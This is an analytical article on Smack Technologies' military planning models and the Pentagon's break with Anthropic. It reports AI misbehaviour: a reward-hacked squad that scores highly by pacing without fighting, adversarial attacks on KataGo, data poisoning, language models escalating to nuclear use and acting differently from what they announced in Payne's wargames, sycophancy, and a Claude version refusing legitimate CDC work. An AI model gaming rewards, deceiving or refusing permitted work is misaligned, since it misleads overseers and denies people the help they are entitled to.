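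Go suits reinforcement learning unusually well because its rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and every finished game has a winner. *IFPV* (2026), a paper on generating and checking military plans, points out that such methods typically rely on predefined states, actions and rewards. In a simulated war, the enemy hides, and people have to estimate the rules, including how often a missile fails. Two competent staffs may also disagree about whether a strike brought victory any closer.

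The method can work even when some information is hidden. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. But AlphaStar competed under the same rules it trained on, while Smack's models train in simulations that may differ from the wars commanders would use them in.

This difference also affects how much human knowledge the models need. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned without any human games and became stronger than its predecessor. Markoff told Defense One that there is "no shortcut" around good human knowledge, and that officers will not find that knowledge in doctrinal manuals. He may well be right about war, because a program that explores freely in a simulator with inexact rules finds the simulator's mistakes as well as good moves.

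However, human reviewers can reject good moves because they look implausible. An expert checking AlphaGo's game move by move might well have marked move 37 as something that would never happen.

### Physics or judgement

Markoff calls the balance between physics and human judgement the hardest technical problem at Smack. He says a model with accurate physics would in theory rediscover today's tactics by itself, but the computation would take far too long. Sensors are especially difficult to simulate because their surroundings affect what they pick up. Smack therefore simplifies the physics and uses officers' knowledge to fill the gaps. Its staff argue over which human rules to accept as a starting point and which to test with the models in case the rules are wrong.

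Starting from human knowledge is normal practice in reinforcement learning. In an MIT lecture, Wu (2026) treats domain knowledge as a remedy for the method's sensitivity to how people set up the problem. Her outline includes reward shaping, which gives extra points for steps towards the goal, and imitation learning, which starts from examples of expert behaviour.

Markoff says that what he learned in the Marines loses relevance every year, so Smack needs a steady supply of people who have served more recently. It often starts by interviewing members of its own growth team, which also wins its contracts and includes many Marine veterans. People with similar careers may share the same blind spots, and no serving American officer has fought a major war against an equal. Where the Air Force and the Navy do things differently, Smack chooses the compromise it thinks best. If that compromise goes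 into the environment, the models will learn it as the normal way to fight, even if neither service adopts it.

### A high score and no enemy killed

An experiment at West Point shows how a model can earn rewards without completing its task. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute that is meant to generate courses of action for small-unit leaders. A simulated squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of the same size in a mock village at Fort Irwin, California. Corbett used a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, because a unit in the field might have something similar, and allowed six hours for training, with the simulation running at 50 times normal speed.

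The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy unit and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed. It lost 5 points if it was destroyed and 0.5 for each of its own soldiers killed. To guide the squad, Corbett added 0.002 points for every decision that moved it closer to the enemy and subtracted 0.0008 for every decision that moved it farther away. He then trained it five times, changing one setting at a time.

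| Training run | Average reward | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Shorter planning horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| No points for individual kills or losses | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three runs with the highest rewards killed nobody. The only run that killed any enemies came fourth.

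According to Corbett, training settled too early on routes that were better than their close alternatives but far from the best. The reward table suggests why. An episode lasts up to 5,000 steps. If the squad makes one decision per step and always moves closer, it can earn 10 points for walking. Killing ten soldiers and destroying their unit earns 9.5 points but ends the episode, so the squad can't earn any more by walking. Even pacing back and forth raises the score, because a step forward adds more points than a step back removes. The squad lost nobody in the three high-scoring runs, so they would have looked successful from the reward alone.

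Even a winning policy would have needed checking against reality, because soldiers in the simulator can't take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery. Corbett concludes that pure reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce plans for small units in time. He proposes having the model start from the leader's own plan and improve it. He has not yet tested this approach, which resembles Smack's use of experts.

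The result does not predict how Omega performs. Corbett trained a new policy for one mission within hours, while Smack can spend months on its scenarios and use larger computers. But Smack also has to turn a commander's aims into a score, and Markoff's account of the training steps leaves out what that score rewards. In their frame-by-frame reviews, his experts might notice a squad walking in circles, but they would have more trouble spotting a campaign plan that scores well without serving the commander's aims.

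### From small boards to larger ones

In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) found that reinforcement learning did much better when it controlled less. Black works at the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, which Smack Technologies named as a customer in March, and Darken works at the Naval Postgraduate School. They write that reinforcement learning's successes in Go and StarCraft have not carried over to combat simulations, where learned agents have yet to surpass people or hand-written rules. In their earlier experiments, agents learned well on boards of up to five by five spaces. Larger boards have far more possible situations, and the training needed rises faster than board size.

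The new experiment used a ten-by-ten board of hexagons, with six or nine units on each side. Players scored points for damaging the enemy and holding cities, and lost points when the enemy did the same. Black and Darken compared three ways of controlling one side: hand-written rules for every unit, a trained model for every unit, or a trained model that chose an area for each group of three units while rules handled the moving and shooting. All three played against the hand-written rules, and the researchers repeated the training with five different sets of scenarios.

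The rules alone averaged about −1, as expected from a side playing against itself. Learning alone averaged −603 and did worse than the rules in every set. The combination averaged 490 and did best in every set, though its results ranged from 13 to 692.

This supports Smack's decision to combine learned models with classical planning. It is weaker evidence against learning alone, because the researchers stopped training after 10 million steps while the models were still improving, and had expected the version that moved every unit to do badly. It also doesn't show that the combination would work against a new enemy, because Black and Darken tested it against the same scripted opponent it had trained against, using the same random seeds to generate the scenarios.

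### Outside the simulator

OpenAI measured the gap between simulation and reality in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), using a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a block to a requested position. The median trial reached the maximum of 50 successful turns in a row in simulation, but only 13 on the real hand. OpenAI had varied the simulated friction, weights and other conditions during training. When it trained a model without those variations, the median on the real hand fell to zero.

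Smack's thousands of variations on each seed scenario are the same kind of remedy, and the robot results suggest that they help a great deal. But they protect only against errors in things someone thought to vary. OpenAI could also test its policy on a real robot hand and count the drops. Smack can compare parts of its simulation with exercises and weapons tests, but it can't check the whole simulation against a real war between great powers.

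In war, an opponent looks for a plan's weak points. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) tested plans in 50 invented scenarios. The plans won 92 per cent of the simulated fights at first, but only 82 per cent when the enemy could choose the best of eight replies. The scenarios and scoring were artificial, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how real plans would perform, but a real enemy would have more than eight replies to choose from.

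In one example from Go, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a program stronger than any human player (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The attacker won more than 97 per cent of the games without playing good Go. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect until too late. Human players learned the trick and beat KataGo too. Several of the same researchers later tested three ways of strengthening KataGo, but newly trained attackers beat all three strengthened versions.

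KataGo still had this weakness after playing millions of games against itself under perfect rules. Smack's models train under imperfect rules, and an enemy would have a strong reason to search for such weaknesses. KataGo's attackers could play against it as often as they liked. An enemy might not have that access to Omega, and would need a copy of it or a long record of how it responds. Running the models at scattered headquarters gives the enemy more places to capture one.

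### What Smack's defences cover

Smack's checks on new data are part of what Markoff, speaking to DefenseScoop, called "offline learning", in which the models don't learn directly from whatever arrives during a fight. This is a sensible defence against data poisoning, where an enemy plants false examples in the data a model learns from. In the bombing example, an enemy could park dummy launchers along a road for a week, and a model trained on that data could learn that launchers appear there often and keep waiting. Smack's checkers might notice the dummies. If they didn't, having many small models would limit the damage and make it easier to repair, as long as the other models didn't depend on the bad one's output.

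Checking the data also takes time, and a new enemy tactic may look just like false data. Smack's models will train against outdated tactics for longer if it waits for confirmation, but accepting data quickly makes poisoned examples more likely to end up in the training set.

None of this would have helped Corbett's squad, whose trouble had nothing to do with enemy data, or KataGo, whose attackers never touched its training data. Offline learning even helped those attackers, because KataGo did not learn from its defeats during the attack. Omega's classical planning algorithms offer some protection of another kind, since they can reject a plan that needs more fuel than an aircraft carries, however highly a trained model rates it. But they have no basis for rejecting a plan that obeys every rule and pursues the wrong target.

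### Whether a general model could do the work

Smack's approach is expensive, and it makes sense only if the military can't get the same result from a general model such as Claude or GPT. In March, Defense One reported the case against general models made by four people, all of whom sell or invest in alternatives. TBPN Digest's *SMAC Technologies raises $32M to build deep reinforcement learning models* (2026) attributes a broader claim to Markoff, that language models are the wrong tool for roughly 80 per cent of military decisions. The page misspells the company's and its co-founder's names, so it may not report the figure exactly as he gave it.

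Language models learn mostly by predicting unlabelled text, and their developers now also train them by reinforcement learning. That summary's explanation of the problem, that the models learn from labelled data and none exists for a war between equals, is therefore a poor description of how they learn. Smack also has no real war to learn from, so it has built a substitute. A developer of general models could train on a similar one if it had the same access to experienced officers.

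As of late 2026, leading general models routinely write and run programs, so they can turn a commander's request into an assignment problem, pass it to a solver and explain the answer. Markoff's claim in March that such models can't do the calculations for a strike is therefore out of date. The Pentagon already uses large language models for planning. Corbett cites Thunderforge, a project that uses them to support planning for whole theatres of war.

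If the language model leaves out the drone that a missile needs to track its target, the solver will return an exact answer to the wrong problem. Smack's database of units and weapons, and the rules it has collected from officers, should make that mistake less likely, but a general model could use the same database. A fair comparison would give Smack's model and a general one the same data, solver and scenario, then count how many of each model's plans experienced officers could carry out.

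A stronger argument is that large models need a connection to a data centre, which troops may not have. Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran who runs the investment firm AIN Ventures, told Defense One that a local model with 85 per cent of the ability beats a better one in a data centre troops can't reach. OpenAI's March contract with the Pentagon limited its models to the cloud. Even a data centre that troops can reach may not be safe, since Iran has targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain. This favours small, local models, but they need not be as specialised as Smack's. Williams says the new start-ups are adapting open-source models for military use, and some of those models are general language models.

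Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander with a doctorate in cognitive science, raised another concern, that large language models often tell users what they want to hear, which is a serious fault in a staff officer. His firm, IntelliGenesis, is working on models that challenge a user's assumptions. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company did not think it safe for the military to rely on its models in combat. A developer's doubts about its own models carry more weight than a rival's criticism, but these doubts concern reliability in general, and the makers of a specialised model would also have to show that it is reliable.

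Smack already uses other companies' language models for limited tasks. General models look capable of reading documents, setting up problems and explaining options. But a small trained model or a classical algorithm still seems better for repairing a plan in seconds on an offline computer.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

A capable model can still give dangerous advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London tested how three general models behaved as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

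On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and then acted at the same time. Each side publicly announced what it intended to do but could secretly do something else. They chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described the options in words and did not number them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only that side knew it was an accident.

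At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer: Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated a lower-level choice by GPT-5.2 to it. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of the choices.

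Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight with a deadline. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario itself. Still, the model had seemed restrained in open-ended games, and a buyer who had run only those would not have known that it was far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

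Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The states were fictional, the models played to win, and no people played the same games for comparison. He does cite an earlier study that found language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne studied large general models making political choices for a whole country. Smack's Omega mostly uses small models that propose targets, weapons and timings within a campaign that people have already decided to fight, and they aren't asked whether to surrender. The study could still matter to Smack if language models play some of the characters in its simulated wars, as Markoff's description suggests. A planning model that trained against an enemy who never backs down would have no chance to learn when a real enemy might.

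## Alpha: a forearm display for troops cut off from headquarters

Omega runs at a headquarters, where officers have desks, power and usually a network. Smack wants Alpha to give troops in the field similar help through a flexible screen worn on the forearm. Markoff told Terrill that the screen replaces the whiteboard he used to wear on his forearm and mark up in grease pencil. He compared it to the sleeve where an American football quarterback carries his plays.

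The screen would show where sensors have found enemy forces, which the whiteboard could also show if someone kept it up to date. It would also offer options for what to do next. Markoff says these would reflect "campaign equities and adjacent units", meaning the needs of the wider campaign and neighbouring troops. For instance, a squad leader who finds a radar might see that the nearest missile is reserved for a strike tomorrow.

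Smack was using the name Alpha before it described any wrist device. The notes to a January podcast episode, Robots and Red Tape's *Decision Dominance* (2026), call Alpha a "tactical edge co-pilot", and in March Smack Technologies listed it as one of two "product suites". Smack Technologies' August release says Alpha will bring the same reasoning to autonomous systems as well as troops, which would be a much bigger job than building a display. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still steered most of the drones in Ukraine remotely and that the drones were not really working together.

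### Wrist or headset

Markoff objects to headsets mainly because eyewear fogs up in hot and humid places. He said anyone who has walked through a jungle at night would rather risk losing an eye to a branch than wear glasses they can't see through. He accepts that a heads-up display could be useful on some missions.

Anduril, a much larger American defence company, puts its display on the soldier's head. Its EagleEye headset, which Nieberg saw at a trade show in May, lays a compass, messages and markers over a 90-degree view of the surroundings (Nieberg, 2026, *The battery for this next-gen headset is built into the ballistic plate*). Grant Hartanov of Anduril argued that the headset lets soldiers keep their heads up and both hands on the rifle. A soldier reading a forearm screen has to look down and turn an arm.

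But headsets have a poor record. Microsoft's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was expected to bring in up to $22 billion before soldiers complained about its weight and shape and said it made them nauseous. Each soldier carried a body-worn computer and three batteries, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. The Army ended testing and production in April 2025.

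Anduril has worked on these complaints. EagleEye's battery sits in the chest plate, and the display on a separate headset Anduril is developing for the Army weighs about 110 grams, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Some functions that took 21 button clicks now take two. Army Rangers tried the Army headset in the field in early August. Anduril has since said that its night-vision bar, which folds down over the glasses, is not right for night use, and the company is redesigning it.

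Markoff's forearm display makes most sense for information that troops can check during a pause, such as a changed route or a new order of targets, much as a quarterback reads his sleeve before a play. A warning that a drone is overhead should appear in front of the eyes, so some units might reasonably want both kinds of display.

Markoff says the hardware is the easy part and the harder question is what an operator needs to see. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that more information improves a decision up to a point and then makes it worse. A forearm display has so little room that the software must leave most things out, and the wearer can't easily tell when it has left out something important.

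### Putting intent into software

Alpha has to work with "little to no connectivity", which Markoff says makes it a much harder problem than Omega. If an enemy cuts communications, American junior leaders will also have to make decisions they have had less chance to practice. *Decentralized Decision Making*, an article from the Marine Corps Association, argues that nearly two decades of uninterrupted communications and live drone video in the Middle East moved decisions far above the level where they belonged.

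Before troops are cut off, headquarters would load each device with a goal, constraints, and what Markoff calls contracts with adjacent units. Software can score possible plans against the goal and rule out any that violate the constraints. A contract is a promise between neighbouring units, such as staying west of a road until noon. A unit may lose nothing by breaking its promise, so the software has to treat the promise as binding.

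Smack has not explained how a small unit's device would take account of the whole theatre's needs. Headquarters could, for example, set the cost that Norkin adds to the assignment formula for each weapon. If headquarters expects to need an interceptor more tomorrow, it can set a high cost, and the local software will hold the interceptor back without needing details of tomorrow's attack.

That cost is only as accurate as the forecast it is based on. If headquarters learns overnight that the attack is not coming, the cost should drop to zero, but a unit that has lost contact will keep saving the interceptor.

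### Two relief teams and one bridge

Another problem can arise in a flood relief operation where two teams share the only bridge still standing in a valley. The bridge has one lane, and a convoy takes an hour to cross. The western team is carrying medicine east, and the eastern team is bringing patients west to a hospital. Headquarters gives the western team the bridge from 10:00 to 11:00 and the eastern team from 11:00 to 12:00.

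At 07:00 the eastern team reports a broken truck and says it can't cross before noon. Then the network fails. The western team runs into a blocked road and will now reach the bridge at 11:00. Its latest information shows the bridge free then, so its software moves the crossing to that time. But the eastern team has repaired the truck and returned to its original slot. The convoys meet in the middle of the bridge, although each plan is the best one available given what that team has heard.

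A contract could have prevented this by barring each team from using the other's slot unless the other had explicitly given it up, whereas a faster solver would not have helped. The eastern team reported a delay but did not give up its slot, so under this rule the western team would have waited until noon. The drawback is that the bridge stands empty for an hour whenever the truck really is beyond repair.

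Whether the rule is worth having depends on *p*, the chance that the eastern team has fixed its truck. Suppose that waiting delays the western team by one hour and that meeting on the bridge delays each team by three. If the western team goes ahead, its own expected delay is 3*p* hours, so a team that considers only itself should wait when *p* is above one in three. The expected delay for both teams together is 6*p* hours, so for the operation as a whole, the western team should wait when *p* is above one in six. When *p* is between those two figures, a team that considers only itself will go ahead even though waiting would reduce the total expected delay. Headquarters therefore has a good reason to write the contract instead of leaving each team to judge.

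Constraints go out of date too. If engineers find at 09:00 that the bridge can carry only half the weight they thought, neither team will hear about it. Headquarters can guard against this by making each permission expire unless renewed, but then a long enough outage stops everyone, even if the bridge is sound. In war, headquarters faces the same choice over permission to fire into an area that friendly troops might have entered since the last message.

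The teams could also have avoided the problem by talking to each other directly instead of through headquarters. The Marine Corps is looking at software for this from a company called Ditto, according to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026). Ditto connects phones, radios and drones so they can share data without a central server. Eric Hanft, a senior vice president at Ditto, said the company has run experiments with American special operations troops and Nordic forces, but he gave no results.

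It is also unclear how hard the Marines have tested their own networks. Their documents describe experiments with "degraded or denied" communications, but Defense One had difficulty learning whether those experiments ever cut off the cloud itself. Defense One takes Russian electronic warfare in Ukraine as a sign that a capable enemy would attack cloud systems first. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures on how long links lasted or how units performed without them.

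### When the link comes back

Like Omega's scattered sites, Alpha would need to send its data whenever a link opens, and the details matter.

Suppose the relief teams share a depot with 500 litres of fuel. While out of contact, each reserves 300 litres, so each team's device shows 200 litres left. If the software keeps only the most recent total when the link returns, everyone still sees 200 litres, and nobody notices the mistake until the fuel runs out. If it combines the two lists of reservations instead, the balance is minus 100 litres, and someone can resolve the shortfall in time. Once a convoy has crossed the bridge or a unit has fired a missile, though, synchronising can only correct the record.

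A short window also limits what a device can send. A slow radio link of 2,400 bits per second can send a 200-byte reservation in less than a second, but needs more than four and a half hours for a five-megabyte photograph. Older military links can't carry the data that modern sensors produce, according to the notes to The Startup Defense's podcast interview *Decision Dominance, Team Culture, and Smack Technologies with Andy Markoff*. Markoff called for autonomous relays to fill the gap.

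Headquarters has also been cut off, so its information about the front is as out of date as the troops' information about the campaign. If headquarters sends a new plan as soon as communication is restored, before reading the troops' reports, the plan could undo a sensible local decision.

### Small models and heavy batteries

A device that has to work alone must store its own model. The memory a model needs is roughly the number of values it has learned, called parameters, multiplied by the space each one takes. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Developers can shrink it to 3.5 gigabytes by rounding every parameter to 4 bits, but this leaves only 16 possible values for each and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A planning network with 5 million parameters needs only about 10 megabytes at 16 bits each.

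Size also affects speed. A language model normally has to read nearly all its parameters from memory for each word fragment it writes. If the device's memory delivers 50 gigabytes per second, the shrunken model can write at most about 14 fragments a second, so a 300-fragment explanation of an option would take over 20 seconds. The small network could choose an action in a tiny fraction of a second.

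Battery life is another constraint. A computer that draws 15 watts would drain a 150-watt-hour wearable battery in ten hours and need eight of them for a three-day patrol, while a computer that draws 2 watts would need only one. Smack has not published Alpha's power use, but The Startup Defense lists Markoff's advice to solve power early, "not after the ruck weighs 200 lbs in batteries".

Large models could still work in the field. AeroVironment, which makes military drones, advertises a body-worn computer with Nvidia graphics chips that it says can classify video and build three-dimensional maps. Quay Barnett, who runs Anduril's work on soldier equipment, told DefenseScoop that he sees a lot of potential in body-worn frontier models. Troops would have to carry the extra weight, but some might accept that for a more capable model.

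The main drawback of a small model is its narrower range. One trained to schedule convoys over a bridge might do that job as well as a model a thousand times larger. But if a local fisherman offers the relief team a ferry, the small model may have no way to represent a ferry, while a general language model could at least discuss the idea.

Small models also don't make up for missing information. Defense One repeats Anthropic's warning that language models may invent information they have not received. A trained planning network has a related fault: it will recommend an action even when the enemy position it relies on is six hours old. Smack could reduce the danger by feeding the age of each report into the model and making communication links fail at random during training. It could also show that age on the screen, which would take little work. A good test would compare the options Alpha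 gives when its data is ten minutes, one hour and six hours old.

### The schedule

Smack's public targets for 2026 and after describe different things:

| Statement | Target | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| March, TBPN Digest | Edge versions with frontline units by the end of 2026 | Software in use |
| August, Stone | 10 to 20 prototype units within six months, so by mid-February 2027 | Hardware for trials |
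| September, Terrill | A working prototype within a year, so by September 2027 | A device that does its job |
| September, Terrill | Possible contracts within two years, so by September 2028 | First sales |

Markoff said in September that Alpha had been in development for about four months, so work began around May and the March target can't have referred to the forearm device as Smack now describes it. The target also comes only from TBPN Digest's error-prone summary.

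The August and September targets are harder to reconcile. Smack may plan to build a batch of screens by February to test fit, brightness and battery life, and then need until September to make the models work on them. Or the schedule may have slipped by several months within two weeks. Terrill published a rendering, so there may not have been a physical device to photograph.

By early December 2026, no reports had turned up of an Alpha prototype, field trial or order, or of edge software reaching frontline units. DefenseScoop's October news concerned only Omega. Anduril plans to deliver 170 redesigned prototypes of its Army headset and to begin testing them in late January or early February, about when Smack's first 10 to 20 units are due. The Army could choose a headset for production in fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028, when Markoff's two years also run out.

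## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Smack announced its first funding on 2 March 2026, three days after President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Reuters later said the break made firms like Smack attractive to the military. Whether that is right depends on what the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about, how far the ban reached and which companies took over Claude's work.

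### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next, relying mostly on undisputed facts.

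Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon was asking Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon wanted to replace all the restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email for three months. In January, as part of an AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use"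 clause in every AI contract.

Anthropic and the Pentagon also quarrelled that month over a real operation. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, Anthropic contacted Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military, about the use of its technology in the raid. Defense One reported that Michael told reporters this was "a whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, because they realised how dependent they were on one supplier. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that the company had no objection to how the military had used its tools.

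Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead take Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

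Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. But both men gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and the contract talks continued. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

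### What the designation does

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers security, and it limits the supplier's use in defence work. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that define this risk differently, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress wrote it in 2010 for the Pentagon | Congress passed it in 2018 |
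| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the appeals court read it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2–1, 25 September |

Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from the computer systems the military uses for tasks such as intelligence, commanding forces and running weapons, whether the supplier sells directly or through another contractor. It gives the Pentagon no power over other agencies' purchases or over defence contractors' work for other customers. Government lawyers conceded in court that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had no legal basis.

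They also accepted that a contractor could use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a Pentagon system without breaching the Section 3252 designation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Pentagon could still forbid this use by other means.

Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred contractors from subcontracting Pentagon work to the company. Contractors could still use Claude on work for other customers, according to the D.C. Circuit's April order, as quoted by longform.social. Amodei (2026) had described the scope of the restrictions in much the same way in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, a day after he received the designation.

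In practice, the damage went further. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. A company with a large Pentagon contract may find that easier than proving which of its staff used Claude for which customer.

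### The Pentagon's case

A military staff that has built its work around one model can't easily replace it during an operation. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael later called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. He also objected to Anthropic specifically. In a court declaration, he said its leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits, which a ship's captain facing incoming missiles would not have time to do.

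At first, Michael also warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. The government's lawyers backed away from that claim. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it can't change the model or shut it down.

The D.C. Circuit majority relied on a stronger argument, which was that a new version of Claude could refuse work that the old one did. The Pentagon needs new versions to keep up, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves during training. The judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

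The Pentagon and its contractors test each version of a model before using it, but testers can only try the requests they think of. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody accused the company of malice. The incident shows that a model's training can interfere with legitimate government work even when its maker wants to help.

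Every supplier of AI models trains them, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than other models whose workings nobody can inspect. Unlike other suppliers, Anthropic had told the Pentagon which lawful uses it objected to. That gave officials a reason to wonder what it might change in the next version, though a company planning secret sabotage would probably not have announced its objections first.

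The dispute is also about who should decide how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they cannot remove Amodei.

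Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the two sides were arguing more about authority than about anything the Pentagon planned to do, and it is harder to see what the Pentagon would have lost in practice by accepting the limits.

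### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability. The limit on weapons could therefore end once the models improved.

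A developer's doubts about its own model deserve weight, but they don't mean the developer should have the final say. A commander with no other defence might reasonably accept a system that makes mistakes.

Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance would stand even if Claude never made a mistake. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Human analysts could study only a few people this way, but a capable model could assemble the records into a picture of the life of everyone in the country. "All lawful uses" would therefore allow surveillance that legislators never had to consider because it used to be impractical.

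I find no easy answer to this in the Pentagon's public statements.

Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, but buying those records is legal. The better reply is that Congress should close this gap in the law, since a limit in one company's contract doesn't stop the government from using another company's model.

Anthropic could also point to its record. The Pentagon had used Claude under both limits without identifying any supply-chain risk, and had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. The government threatened both to force Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential and to exclude it because it was dangerous, then kept using the model for months. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, a newer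 Anthropic model. All this is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. It fits better with a fear of long-term dependence, because an agency can keep using a product while it looks for a replacement.

### OpenAI's cloud-only terms

OpenAI announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the break. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national-security work, said the contract allowed access only through a cloud API, which lets software send requests to a model in a data centre. She argued that the Pentagon therefore could not build OpenAI's models directly into weapons or sensors, because autonomous systems have to run their models on board.

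Anthropic had relied on a promise that it could not check. OpenAI's safeguard is easier to verify because it requires the model to run in the cloud. It works best against a drone that has to choose a target after losing its link. It does less when the link holds, because a model in a data centre could pick the target and other software could pass the coordinates to the drone. Any protection against mass surveillance has to come from other terms, since analysts would do that work in data centres anyway.

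OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked in March. He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI.

The cloud rule that Mulligan presented as a safeguard applies only to OpenAI. The Pentagon can still buy models for edge devices from other companies. This leaves a gap in the market for Smack, which is developing Alpha for troops who have no link to a data centre.

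### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin suspended the government's measures, including Trump's order to other agencies. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

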